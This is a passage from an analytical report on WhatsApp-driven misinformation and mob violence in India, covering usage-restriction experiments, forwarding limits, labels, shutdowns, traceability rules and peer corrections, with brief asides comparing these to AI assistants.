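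The study's participants may also have been more reflective than the average user, because local organisations with a record of democratic grassroots work helped to find them. The researchers rated each type of user as very high, high, medium or low risk by judging from conversations, not by measuring frequency. WhatsApp paid for the research under an award scheme, and the researchers conclude that observers have overestimated the role of the technology. But the company had no say over the findings, and the researchers call for stricter limits on forwarding than WhatsApp had adopted.

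*The Big Story* argued that the government could itself be accused of evading responsibility for a grave law and order problem by blaming WhatsApp. Critics quoted by the Pulitzer Center point to understaffed and politicised police forces and to attackers who expect no punishment. The victims' social status also mattered. Kalidas Shinde, a researcher from the same nomadic community as the men killed in Rainpada, says that others have long ostracised it. These conditions, like lynching itself, existed before the rumour. They explain why a crowd might attack five beggars, but not why mobs in several distant states began accusing strangers of the same crime within a few months.

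### Paying people to use WhatsApp less

Experiments can help estimate what people would have believed without WhatsApp, which interviews can't show. Since almost everyone with a smartphone already has the app, researchers have to restrict part of its use for one group and compare that group with people who use it as usual. Asking people to give it up completely would be impractical and ethically doubtful, because they need it for work and family.

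Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran an experiment around Brazil's 2022 presidential election that removed only pictures, videos and audio, the formats in which most rumours travel. The treatment group switched off automatic media downloads and agreed not to open any media for three weeks. According to Ventura (2024), in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, 773 people enrolled through Facebook advertisements, and the control group followed the same rules for only three days. Participants sent screenshots of their phones' storage records to show that they had complied. A few days after the vote, they were given a list of false rumours and true headlines and said which they had come across and which they thought were true.

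The treatment group recalled fewer false rumours than the control group, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group recalled fewer of them than about 65 per cent of the control group did. The treatment group also recalled less true news, but that drop was considerably smaller. The two groups did not detectably differ in how accurately they judged the claims, in political polarisation or in well-being.

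The average hid opposite changes in two groups. Participants who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became significantly worse. The second group may have lost useful news that they had been getting through the app. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, though, and splitting a sample after the fact can produce differences by chance.

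*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* describes a larger version that three of that study's four researchers and two others ran in India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024. For four weeks before their country's election, some participants avoided multimedia and others limited WhatsApp to ten minutes a day (one slide in a later presentation has five). The control groups again followed these rules for only three days. Participants could earn 15 dollars for surveys and screenshots, and the treatment groups could earn a further 45 if they kept to the rules. Ventura (2025) reports that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 finished, 653 of them in India.

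Participants who had cut down on WhatsApp had seen less misinformation, fewer uncivil political discussions and less political news. They were no better at telling true headlines from false ones in the final survey, which showed them four of each. Their feelings towards other parties and other ethnic or religious groups did not change, and neither did their policy views. They reported feeling better, particularly if they had spent the time on activities away from the phone. An early analysis of the Indian and South African data found an exception for identity-based prejudice in India, the outcome closest to the hatred that Banaji and colleagues describe. Ventura labelled that analysis "very preliminary", and the paper's abstract reports no change in political attitudes.

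The null results on belief have limits that follow from the number of participants. As a rule of thumb, a study with two equal groups of *n* people has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect if it is at least

smallest detectable effect in SD ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*).

If the 653 Indian participants had been split evenly into two groups, the study could reliably have detected effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. For all 2,220 participants, the threshold is about 0.12. Statistical adjustments can lower these thresholds somewhat. The study could easily have missed a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which might still matter in a close election. But the results count against the popular idea that using WhatsApp for a month before a vote transforms what people believe.

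One reason may be that the same claims reach people by other routes. Banaji and colleagues found that television channels, politicians' speeches and WhatsApp messages often carried the same stories at the same time, so some users who checked a forwarded message against the television news found it confirmed. Participants who stop opening videos can still hear the claims on television or from relatives.

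Besides missing headlines, people who use WhatsApp less can lose access to useful discussions. In Ujjain, young Dalit men told Banaji and colleagues about groups where they discussed their rights, a subject the mainstream media largely neglect. VoxDev, a site that summarises development economics, lists another Indian study, which found that social media groups could improve voters' knowledge but might also polarise their preferences.

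### Rare violence and average effects

The experiments could hardly have detected the reported killings, so they do not contradict the reports. The BBC counted 20 attacks between April and July 2018. On the generous assumptions that 2,000 people took part in or watched each one and that all of them used WhatsApp, 40,000 people would have been involved, or one in 5,000 of the 200 million Indians then on the app. A random sample of 653 users would contain 0.13 of them on average, so it would most likely contain none.

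The studies' recruitment method widens the gap. Participants had to respond to an advertisement on Meta's platforms and send regular screenshots to a research team, which probably excluded most people who had only recently learned to use a phone. The researchers also asked about election rumours, on which many voters have firm loyalties, rather than rumours about strangers stealing children. Finally, they assigned individuals rather than whole villages to treatment, but if one man in Rainpada had stopped opening videos in June 2018, his neighbours would still have told him about the rumoured kidnappers.

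The killings do not show that WhatsApp was necessary. In one case that a Mumbai journalist described to Banaji and colleagues, Hindu villagers found animal remains near the house of a Muslim family that had just held a wedding feast. Someone photographed the remains and wrote that the family had slaughtered a cow. Within minutes a crowd of several thousand gathered and assaulted the father. The journalist believed that they attacked him only because most of them had seen the message. Banaji and colleagues accept that the message set off the attack at that moment, but argue that it did so because some people were already waiting for a reason to attack. Without phones, the accusation would probably have spread more slowly and drawn fewer people, though whether the father would have escaped is a guess.

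The best evidence that the app made a difference is that mobs in Jharkhand, Assam and Tamil Nadu acted after people had circulated the same shortened video from Karachi. Word of mouth alone would not have carried identical footage that far. The number of WhatsApp users alone does not explain the timing of the attacks. Twenty of the 23 fatal attacks the BBC counted fell within four months, although the app had already reached 200 million Indian users in February 2017. Its user base then doubled by mid-2019, while the highest count of deaths rose from 36 to nearly 50, which suggests that the killings slowed as the number of users grew. WhatsApp had restricted forwarding by then, and police had made many arrests, so the slowdown has several possible causes. The app seems to have raised the risk considerably while a particular rumour was spreading, and much less at other times.

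A trial of an AI assistant would have the same problem. A trial with a few thousand users can show whether the average person ends up better or worse informed, but it would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in a million. Among 100 million weekly users, that harm would affect a hundred people. Finding such cases requires incident reports, police records and news reporting.

### Harm to women and to health

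Some of the harm that forwarded messages do involves no false claim. Women told Banaji and colleagues about men who used their photographs without permission, blackmailed them or sent them pornography. In Muzaffarnagar, in Uttar Pradesh, a phone-shop employee described the case of an accredited social health activist (ASHA), a local woman whom the public health system trains to link villagers to care. Men had filmed her rape and circulated the video on WhatsApp, and she died soon afterwards, by suicide according to news reports. Forwarding the video did harm that a fact-check could not have prevented.

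Health misinformation is harder to trace. Banaji and colleagues did not examine it systematically and warn that their conclusions about who spreads falsehoods do not apply to it. *Don't talk to strangers* surveyed a representative panel of Brazilian internet users twice during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that people who belonged to WhatsApp groups with strangers became more misinformed about the disease over time. Using WhatsApp for news was not linked to such an increase overall, but it was among supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, then the president. People drawn to false claims may also be more likely to join groups with strangers, so the study cannot show that the groups caused the change. It also measured beliefs about the virus, not whether people fell ill or refused treatment because of them.

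## Forwarding limits, labels and shutdowns

In July 2018, at the height of the kidnapping rumours, India's information technology ministry threatened to treat WhatsApp as an abettor of the violence unless it did more about the messages, Sturdee reported. WhatsApp could not read the messages, but it could change how every phone handled them. Over the next four years it made forwarding harder and labelled forwarded messages. Officials also shut down the internet in some areas, and the ministry demanded a way to find out who had first sent a message.

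### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp announced its first forwarding limits on 19 July in the blog post *More changes to forwarding* (2018). Until then, a user could forward a message to more than 250 chats at once. According to Engadget (2018), the new cap was 20 chats worldwide and five in India, where WhatsApp said people forwarded more than in any other country. WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button next to pictures and videos for Indian users. Six months later, it extended the five-chat limit to everyone, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*.

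| Date | Most chats per forwarding action | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | Melo and colleagues |
| July 2018 | 20 worldwide, 5 in India | Engadget |
| January 2019 | 5 worldwide | WhatsApp |
| April 2020 | 1 for messages labelled "forwarded many times", 5 for others | WhatsApp |
| Spring 2022 | 5 for messages already forwarded once, of which only 1 may be a group | WABetaInfo |

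WABetaInfo, a site that tracks test versions of the app, saw the 2022 rule first in such versions, and WhatsApp then released it gradually.

All these limits apply to a single forwarding action, so someone who has forwarded a video to five chats can select it again and send it to five more. The limits work by making mass forwarding tedious, which deters a casual user more than a party worker whose job is to send the video to fifty groups.

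### What the company measured

Only WhatsApp can count all forwards, and it has released very few figures. In April 2020 the company wrote that its earlier limits had reduced forwards worldwide by 25 per cent. The fall is modest given that the cap went from 256 to five, which suggests that most people had rarely come near the old maximum.

The figure for the 2020 rule is more impressive. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) quotes a company statement that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70 per cent within about two weeks. The rule could have produced much of that drop even if nobody had lost interest in forwarding. If people had been sending each such message to a little over three chats at a time and now sent it to one, the total would fall by 70 per cent.

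The number covers the whole world, so it doesn't show what happened in India. It also doesn't measure how many of the messages that disappeared were false. The two weeks fell in the first wave of COVID-19 lockdowns, just after a surge in forwarding that WhatsApp had described as overwhelming for some users. Part of that surge might have subsided anyway. The count also missed videos that people saved and sent as new messages.

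The one-chat rule applies only to messages labelled "forwarded many times", which make up roughly one message in a hundred. Ordinary forwards were much more common in the chats that Garimella and Chauchard collected, especially in India. The limit for ordinary forwards remained five chats.

### Simulating the limits

Melo and colleagues tried to estimate what the limits did to the spread of a message. They took the public political groups they had joined in India, Brazil and Indonesia and simulated a rumour passing through them, using a model that epidemiologists apply to infections. Each user is in one of three states:

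- Susceptible users have not received the message.
- Exposed users have received it in at least one group but have not shared it.
- Infected users have shared it.

The model has three parameters. Virality (α) is the probability that an exposed user shares the message, and exposition (β) is the rate at which exposed users become infected. The two definitions overlap, and the researchers set both to 0.1 in several runs. The forward limit (φ) is the maximum number of groups an infected user can send the message to.

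The simulation starts with one infected user, chosen at random, who sends the message to at most φ groups, which exposes all the members of those groups. Some of them become infected and send it to at most φ groups of their own. This repeats until the spread stops or everyone is infected. The researchers ran the simulation with φ at 5, the limit in 2019, at 20, the previous limit, and at 256, which was still the limit for broadcast lists, a separate function for sending one message to many contacts.

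With all three limits, the message could reach the entire network within about 60 rounds, though lower limits slowed it, above all in the large Indian network. When the researchers varied the message's virality (α) from 0.001 to 1, they found that limits slowed its spread to the whole network about tenfold at every level. In their conclusion, they report a delay of "up to two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold, compared with the limit of 256. The tenfold figure is safer to quote because it is reported with the experiment itself.

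A tenfold delay could matter a lot, because most images disappear from these groups within two days. Melo and colleagues tested this by setting each round to one minute and making infected users wait before sharing, for times drawn from the real data. In India, using the intervals between real posts of the same image, 60 per cent of users were exposed within 200 minutes even with the limit of five. In Indonesia, the message took more than two weeks to infect over 80 per cent of users. The Indian intervals were so short partly because of automated, spam-like posting, so the result may reflect this more than sharing by ordinary people.

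The finding that forwarding limits delay viral messages without stopping them depends partly on the model's assumptions. In the basic version, nobody recovers by losing interest or learning that the message is false, and exposed users keep getting chances to share it, so almost any message eventually reaches everyone in a connected network. To address this, the researchers gave the message a maximum lifetime. With a limit of five and α and β at 0.1, a message that lasted 100 rounds exposed more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds infected nearly all of them. These results are better evidence that a limit of five is too high to contain a message that one in ten people would share. However, few messages are that popular, and the researchers didn't simulate a limit of one, which WhatsApp introduced after their study.

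They proposed a quarantine, in which WhatsApp would temporarily switch off forwarding for suspect messages or users, ideally around round 50, when many people had seen a message but few had shared it. WhatsApp can't judge a message by its content, so it would have to identify suspect messages or users by signs such as the forwarding count. The 2020 rule resembles a mild form of this proposal.

### Why one chat differs from five

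A simple calculation shows why a limit of one could do what a limit of five could not. Suppose a fixed share *p* of the members of each group forward a message, each group has *n* members, and each person who forwards it sends it to *k* groups. Each forwarder then creates, on average,

new forwarders = *p* × *n* × *k*.

A message spreads if each person who forwards it leads, on average, more than one other person to forward it, and dies out if that average is below one. Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, report an average of 33 members in the groups they collected from a Jharkhand village. If 1 per cent of members forward a message, each forwarder creates 0.33 new forwarders for every group they send it to. Forwarding to five groups creates 1.65 new forwarders, so the message spreads, while forwarding to one group creates only 0.33, so it soon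 disappears.

The real rule lets users forward a message to five chats until it has been through five forwards, and to only one chat after that. Under the same assumptions, a message that starts with one person reaches about 86 groups in the first five rounds of forwarding. The one-chat limit then applies, and the next five rounds add only about 18 groups, for a total of roughly 105. Without the one-chat limit, ten rounds would reach about 1,140. The 2022 rule should cut the spread further because it restricts messages to one group from the second forward onwards.

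The result is sensitive to group size. Liu and colleagues found an average of about 81 members per group in the larger sample from Uttar Pradesh.

| Groups per forwarder (*k*) | New forwarders, 33-member groups | New forwarders, 81-member groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 4.05 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 16.2 |
| 256 | 84 | 207 |

In groups of 81 members, a message still dies out at *k* = 1 if 1 per cent of people forward it, but not if 1.3 per cent do.

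The calculation leaves out overlap between groups, repeated forwarding and broadcast lists. Overlap slows a message down, because the same men belong to the caste group, the village group and the party group, so many recipients have already seen it. At *k* = 5 and 33 members, growth would stop if about 40 per cent of the people in each new group had already received the message. Repeated forwarding speeds it up. If people who forward a labelled message send it to four groups one after another, the number of new forwarders rises from 0.33 to 1.32, and the message spreads again. Bulk-messaging software can do this hundreds of times. Broadcast lists also reach many people at once.

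All these limits were in force when Liu and colleagues collected their data. They estimated that each group passed a piece of misinformation on to 3.68 further groups, which corresponds to *p* × *n* × *k* in the calculation above. In a group of 81 members, this would happen if about 4.5 per cent of members each forwarded it to one group, or if about 1 per cent each forwarded it to four or five. The limits had not brought these messages below the threshold. However, the estimate applies to the messages that spread best, because the researchers left out any that appeared in only one donated group. It therefore excludes false messages that the limits stopped early, and it doesn't show how many groups the successful ones would have reached without limits.

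### What the limits cost

The limits also slow harmless messages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares a forwarding limit to a transaction cost because it makes any message harder to send to many people, whether or not it is harmful. WhatsApp introduced the strictest limit in the first weeks of the pandemic, when, as the company acknowledged, people were forwarding useful information, prayers and calls to support health workers.

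The one-chat limit slows false messages somewhat more than others, because they travel through longer chains and so run into it more often. But only 20 per cent of the labelled items in the Uttar Pradesh sample were misinformation, so for every false item the rule slowed, it also slowed about four others, some hateful or partisan and most harmless. The inconvenience is small, as the sender only has to tap a few more times. This is a good argument for slowing messages rather than blocking them when the platform can't tell which ones are false.

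### How people read the labels

The "Forwarded" label dates from July 2018 and "Forwarded many times" from 2019. They are meant to show that the sender did not write the message, but they disappear when someone saves a video and sends it as a new message. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about ten million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. It found that when at least one copy of a media item carried the "Forwarded many times" label, 59 per cent of the duplicates lacked it. Some of these duplicates must have come through chains too short to require the label. The receiver can't tell them from copies that lost the label when they were saved and sent again, and may take a missing label to mean that the message is original. Text copied from an AI assistant and pasted into a chat also arrives without a label, under the sender's name.

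Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?*, tested the effect of WhatsApp's forwarded label in Singapore. Each of 266 WhatsApp users saw two screenshots of messages about homosexuality, a divisive subject there, one with the label and one without. They rated each message's credibility from 1 to 7. The average was 3.47 without the label and 3.27 with it, a difference of just under 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was about the same whether or not people agreed with the message.

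Participants became slightly more sceptical, but the messages expressed opinions, so the experiment can't show whether the label helps people tell true messages from false ones. The participants were also very different from first-time internet users in India, as 60 per cent had a university degree. WhatsApp funded the study through its research awards.

In interviews and group discussions with another 64 people, Tandoc and colleagues found that people understood the label in different ways. Some took it as a reason to check the message, as WhatsApp intended, or to ignore it. Others thought it meant nobody had altered the original, which made an instruction from a professor more trustworthy. One participant thought the double arrow on much-forwarded messages made them "more reliable", because more people had passed them on. An older woman was happy that friends had thought of her. A few people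 had not noticed the labels until the interviewer mentioned them.

Hall and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Garimella and colleagues cite, also found that users interpreted the labels in different ways, and suggested making the link to misinformation more explicit. Mozilla wanted WhatsApp to add the words "Highly forwarded: please verify" around elections, along with an extra step before forwarding and a cap of 50 people on broadcast lists. Clearer words would help people who now misread the arrows. But anyone who took "please verify" to mean "probably false" would be wrong about most labelled messages, if the Uttar Pradesh figures are typical. A written warning would also be of little use to people who watch the video but can't read the label.

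### Shutting down the internet

Indian authorities can order telephone companies to cut off mobile data in a district or a whole state. They did so in several places during the 2018 killings, while also sending out patrols and running awareness campaigns. In July, Sturdee reported "limited success so far" from these measures. In the north-east, a mob had beaten to death a man whom officials had sent out to dispel the rumours. Sturdee's judgement is a reporter's, made in the middle of the crisis, and it doesn't separate the effect of the shutdowns from that of the patrols and campaigns.

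The timing of the attacks may partly explain the poor results. In Rainpada, people had been forwarding the warnings for about a week before the attack. Cutting off data that day would not have removed the video from their phones or made them forget the rumour. To prevent the killings, officials would have had to act days earlier in every district where similar messages were circulating, because they could not have known which village was in danger. A shutdown might still help after a first attack by making it harder to summon a larger crowd or spread footage that provokes revenge.

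The best-known statistical study of shutdowns outside the kidnapping cases is by the political scientist Jan Rydzak, who in 2019 compared daily records of protests and shutdowns in India in 2016. He found that violent protest tended to increase during shutdowns, while peaceful protest did not. He suggested that peaceful protest depends more on communication, so people who cannot organise a march may riot instead. But officials tend to cut the internet where they expect trouble, so part of the increase might have happened anyway, and the findings may not apply to mobs that form around a rumour. In 2021 a parliamentary committee criticised the government for keeping no central records of shutdowns and never studying whether they work.

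The harms of a shutdown are clearer. It stops false messages, but it also stops police appeals for calm and corrections such as BOOM's article on the Karachi video. It interrupts payments, work and medical consultations for everyone in the area, and would now cut people off from AI assistants too.

### Tracing the first sender

In the same July 2018 statement, the ministry asked WhatsApp to make provocative messages traceable when officials requested it. WhatsApp replied that messages would stay end-to-end encrypted. The two positions conflict because, according to WABetaInfo, the forwarding count does not record who forwarded a message, so police who want to find the author have to work backwards from one phone to the next.

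The government turned its request into a legal duty in February 2021. Its Information Technology Rules require large messaging services to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. Such orders can be made for serious offences, including threats to public order and sexual violence, but only when less intrusive means would not work. They cannot require the service to hand over the text of the message. If the message came from abroad, the first person to send it within India counts as the originator.

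Engineers have proposed two main ways to trace a message to its first sender. The app could attach the first sender's identity to the message and each forward of it, or the company could store a digital fingerprint of every message with the account that first sent it. Both would apply to everyone, because nobody knows in advance which message the police will ask about. WhatsApp argues that tracing would break the promise of encryption and expose people who have done nothing wrong, such as a journalist's source. The government replies that privacy is not absolute, and that without tracing, people who incite violence can stay anonymous as their messages are forwarded. If the messages behind the lynchings are incitement, as Arun argues, finding their authors is ordinary police work.

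Tracing would be most useful for a new, local message like the rumour about the black SUV in Assam, which had a single author and probably few copies. It would be much less useful for old footage. Whoever cut the ending off the Karachi video was responsible for the deception, but the first person to send the clip on WhatsApp in India may have found it elsewhere and believed it. Each person who saved and re-sent the video would look like a new originator. Fingerprints have similar problems. A slight crop changes an exact fingerprint, and a looser one would match unrelated messages that look alike. Liu and colleagues, who used loose fingerprints to follow messages, point out that even if a platform could find every copy of an item, the copies might belong to two separate chains with different starting points.

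WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to privacy. At a hearing in April 2024, its lawyer said that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption. The judges said that privacy rights were not absolute and that the two sides would have to find a balance, and they adjourned the case until August without a ruling. WhatsApp has stayed in India and kept its encryption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, still gives that encryption as the reason the platform regulates how messages travel rather than what they contain.

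## Trust in the sender, and corrections from peers and fact-checkers

WhatsApp cannot read messages, so recipients have to judge them. Many judge a message by who sent it, and they seldom object in the group when they think it is false. Experiments suggest that objecting would do some good, but estimates of how much vary widely. Fact-checking organisations have set up tiplines where users can ask about a message without embarrassing the person who sent it.

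### Whose messages people believe

In 2018 the BBC World Service studied how ordinary Indians decide what to believe and pass on. *Duty, Identity, Credibility* (Chakrabarti, Stengel and Solanki, 2019) describes more than 120 hours of interviews with 40 people in ten cities, from Mumbai and Delhi to Varanasi and Raipur. For a week, participants sent the researchers whatever they found interesting on WhatsApp and Facebook. The researchers then visited them at home, went through their feeds with them and showed them messages known to be false. They avoided the words "fake news" at first to see whether people would notice false messages unprompted. Google and Twitter co-sponsored the study but had no say in it.

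The participants received far more messages than they could read. They left many unopened and used the sender's name to decide which of the rest deserved attention and belief. Asked about a false message from a friend, a 24-year-old woman in Vijayawada said, "why would he send anything fake to me?" According to the BBC's *Nationalism a driving force behind fake news in India, research shows* (2018), a news summary of the work, people assumed they could trust messages from family and friends and forward them without checking.

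Trust was more selective in the interviews. A 27-year-old man in Mumbai believed anything his mother's brother sent, because that uncle knew a lot about the world, but he instantly mistrusted the uncles in his home town and didn't open most of their forwards. Participants most trusted people they considered learned or important, and saw some relatives as spammers. Chakrabarti and colleagues found this pattern at all ages and levels of education, but with 40 participants this is only an impression.

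Participants cared much less about where a message originally came from. They knew some sources were more reliable than others, but with so many messages arriving they didn't bother to check. Many also thought television channels chased ratings or served a party, so the news had little authority compared with a friend's message. One young man in Chennai considered social media the only unbiased source because ordinary people posted there.

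In *Accost, Accede, or Amplify*, Varanasi, Pal and Vashistha (2022) interviewed rural and urban Indians about COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp. They found that villagers of higher social status heavily influenced how marginalised villagers judged and responded to messages. Urban users took doubtful messages to someone whose expertise they relied on, while rural users discussed them together in person. A villager's trust in a message may therefore depend more on the sender's standing in the village than on whether the sender is a relative.

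### The same post under different names

Interviews cannot easily separate the effect of the sender from that of the message. For *Examining Source Effects on Perceptions of Fake News in Rural India*, Shahid, Mare and Vashistha (2022) separated them by showing people identical Facebook posts about COVID-19 under different names. They recruited 319 city residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 159 people from 41 villages in Uttar Pradesh through a local organisation. Each participant saw posts from one kind of source: friends, family, strangers, celebrities, journalists, news outlets or nobody identifiable. For friends and family, the researchers asked participants for links to three people's profiles and put their names and pictures on the posts. Participants rated their trust in each post from 1 to 5 and said whether they would share it.

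City residents gave false posts a median trust rating of 4 if they seemed to come from family and 3 if they came from anyone else. Villagers gave false posts a 4 only if they came from journalists. None of these differences between sources was statistically significant for either group. Villagers' willingness to share differed more between sources, and several of those differences were significant.

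| Apparent source | Credible posts villagers would share | False posts villagers would share |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 51% | 52% |
| News outlet | 44% | 45% |
| Stranger | 42% | 37% |
| No source | 38% | 36% |
| Celebrity | 37% | 27% |
| Friend | 20% | 10% |
| Family | 13% | 12% |

These villagers were less willing to pass on a relative's post than a stranger's, which is hard to reconcile with the BBC interviews. The experiment had only about 23 villagers for each source, so a few unusual people could have shifted any of the figures. Someone who had just supplied a link to a cousin's profile may also have suspected that the cousin had never posted it. Facebook is also more public than a family's WhatsApp group. The result counts against the assumption that villagers believe whatever their families send, though it doesn't overturn the BBC's account of WhatsApp. Villagers' readiness to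 share posts from journalists suggests that they respect sources that look official, and some may extend that respect to an AI assistant.

Villagers rated credible and false posts about the same, whereas city residents trusted the credible ones more. Shahid and colleagues conclude that rural users are more susceptible to false news. But their method of choosing posts favoured the city sample. They tested a longer list on 40 Mechanical Turk workers, then kept credible posts that most workers trusted and false ones that most were unsure about. The city residents were also recruited through Mechanical Turk. The villagers saw only two false posts, and one was about infections in a Mumbai apartment block, which people in rural Uttar Pradesh could hardly judge. The villagers were also not typical newcomers to the internet, since 64 per cent had a university degree.

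### Passing on a message without believing it

People also forward messages they doubt. In the experiment, villagers were willing to share about 17 per cent of the posts they did not trust at all. Varanasi and colleagues found that both rural and urban users knowingly forwarded misinformation. Villagers passed on very local rumours, while city users forwarded messages to avoid the effort of assessing them.

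Chakrabarti and colleagues describe several motives for forwarding messages. One participant forwarded a message with "Jai Shree Ram" added to show fondness for the god Ram, and did not mean to endorse the rest of it. Others felt a duty to pass on a health tip in case it helped someone. They saw little harm if it turned out to be false, and left the receiver to check it.

Some people forwarded a doubtful message to find out whether it was true, usually without saying so. They expected that somebody knowledgeable in the group would tell them if it was false. If nobody replies, the sender may take the silence as confirmation, while everyone else sees the message under a familiar name with no sign of the sender's doubts.

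### Why few people object

Garimella (2023) studied two large collections of WhatsApp chats, one from public groups and one from private groups, and found that members seldom corrected one another. When they did, they usually made a polite request that alerted the sender to the misinformation, and the sender often ignored it.

People choose which groups to send a message to, which keeps many messages from anyone likely to disagree. A 62-year-old man in Chennai told the BBC's researchers that he shared a message with his cousins but not with his lawyers' group, where his views were in the minority. A 34-year-old man in Raipur said of his group for the Kanyakubj, a Brahmin community, "we share many things on that without thinking". He did not do this in his group for the city's doctors, who would probably have been better at spotting a false health claim.

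When members do complain about a message, they may object that it does not belong in the group, not that it is false. One screenshot in the BBC study shows a member asking another not to share such messages and calling on the group's administrator to pay attention. A man in Delhi described a cricket group where arguments about Prime Minister Modi could go on until one in the morning. The administrator would remind everyone that the group was for cricket. Enforcing a group's topic keeps the peace, but it stops corrections as effectively as rumours.

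Varanasi and colleagues found that misinformation caused bitterness and conflict, so someone who knows a message is false has a reason to keep quiet. The New Delhi woman who had been close to her uncle until he started forwarding anti-Muslim messages had to choose whether to speak up within her own family. In a village where a few high-status people shape everyone's opinion, a poorer neighbour risks more by contradicting them.

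Chat records miss some of the doubt people express, however. Varanasi and colleagues report that villagers discuss messages in person, so a false claim that no one disputes in the chat can still be questioned at the tea stall.

### Two experiments on correction by peers

Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024), in *“I Don’t Think That’s True, Bro!” Social Corrections of Misinformation in India*, tested what happens when somebody objects to misinformation. Chowdhury (2020), in *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?*, describes an early version of the study for BOOM. The researchers recruited more than 5,000 Hindi speakers through Facebook and showed them screenshots of nine WhatsApp conversations about politics, health, sport and other subjects, in which an unknown user made a claim and another replied. The reply was "thank you" in the control version, and in the others it ranged from plain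 disbelief to a rebuttal that cited a source such as the fact-checker Alt News or the *Times of India*.

Participants who saw a correction believed the false claims substantially less, including claims tied to group identities such as religion. Party loyalty often weakens the effect of corrections in Western studies, but it did not do so consistently here. Adding a source made the correction more effective in only a minority of cases, and then only slightly. A stranger's unexplained expression of doubt reduced belief about as much as a documented rebuttal.

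The later experiment gave a less encouraging result. Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. A third saw only the posts. Another third also saw a short user comment under four of the false posts saying that the claim was untrue. For the rest, the comment included a link to a fact-check, with its headline and publisher visible. Participants then rated how accurate each claim was and how likely they would be to share it, both from 0 to 3. The table gives the fall in the average rating compared with people who saw no comment.

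| Country | Belief, comment only | Belief, comment with link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.0% | 10.8%* | 5.7% | 11.6%* |
| Brazil | 5.7% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 7.4% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 8.4% |

(* Statistically significant.)

Every rating fell, but only the two marked reductions in India were statistically significant. The larger was 0.17 points on the four-point scale. In India, comments with a link lowered ratings about twice as much as those without, but this difference could be due to chance. Corrections did not make people more suspicious of the true posts.

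Badrinathan worked on both studies, but their designs differ in several ways that could explain the gap in their results.

| | Badrinathan and Chauchard | Altay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indian participants | about 5,100 Hindi speakers, recruited through Facebook | 1,000 members of an online survey panel, shown posts in English |
| Setting | WhatsApp conversations | Facebook posts with comments |
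| Subjects | politics, health, sport and others | COVID-19 only, in March 2021 |
| Comparison group saw | a reply saying "thank you" | no reply |
| Correction | anything from plain disbelief to a sourced rebuttal | one short comment, with or without a link |

The comparison groups may matter most. "Thank you" shows another person accepting the claim, and it could have made participants more likely to believe it than no reply would have. If so, part of the measured effect came from removing an endorsement. Altay and colleagues compared a correction with no reply, which is how most false messages in the Jharkhand village were met. Their figures are probably the better guide to what one extra objection would achieve there.

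The subject matter may have had a similar effect, because by March 2021 Indians had lived with the pandemic for a year and had probably made up their minds about many of the claims. Low initial belief in the posts can't explain the small effects in India, where the average rating was around 1.5 out of 3. In Britain the average was only about 0.85, which left little for a correction to change.

Altay and colleagues had about 333 people per version in each country. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the WhatsApp experiments, comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. The Indian result for comments without a link therefore suggests that their effect is small, and possibly zero, but doesn't prove that they don't work. The study of Hindi speakers was much larger, but it divided its participants among more kinds of reply.

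Both experiments measured opinions right after participants saw the correction, so neither shows whether the effect lasts. Altay and colleagues also point out that asking people to rate a post's accuracy makes them think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling.

Participants in both studies saw claims and corrections from people they didn't know, so neither study reproduced the relationship that makes a message credible in a family group. A nephew who contradicts his uncle might be less effective than a stranger because the uncle has higher standing, or more effective because the family knows him. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) cites a study by Pasquetto and colleagues that supports the second possibility. It found that people passed on debunkings at a high rate when they received them from someone close.

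### Why the number of corrections matters more

The disputed size of the effect matters less than how rarely people object. In the Jharkhand village, a group member objected to only one of 158 false viral messages. If that objection lowered belief by 10.8 per cent, the largest effect on belief that Altay and colleagues measured, the average fall across all 158 messages would be about 0.07 per cent (10.8 ÷ 158). If it cut belief in half, the average fall would still be only about 0.3 per cent. Making objections ten times as common would reduce belief far more than making each one twice as persuasive.

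The Hindi study's researchers drew a similar conclusion. Chowdhury reports that they suggested a WhatsApp button that lets users express doubt about a message with one tap. Since expressing doubt without a source worked about as well as citing one, the button would lose little by leaving sources out. It would save users effort, but they would still risk family arguments unless it hid who had pressed it. An anonymous button, however, would let party workers cast doubt on true messages too.

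Altay and colleagues see more promise in corrections built into platforms, such as Community Notes on X, where users write notes and a politically mixed crowd selects the best. WhatsApp can't do this because its messages are encrypted.

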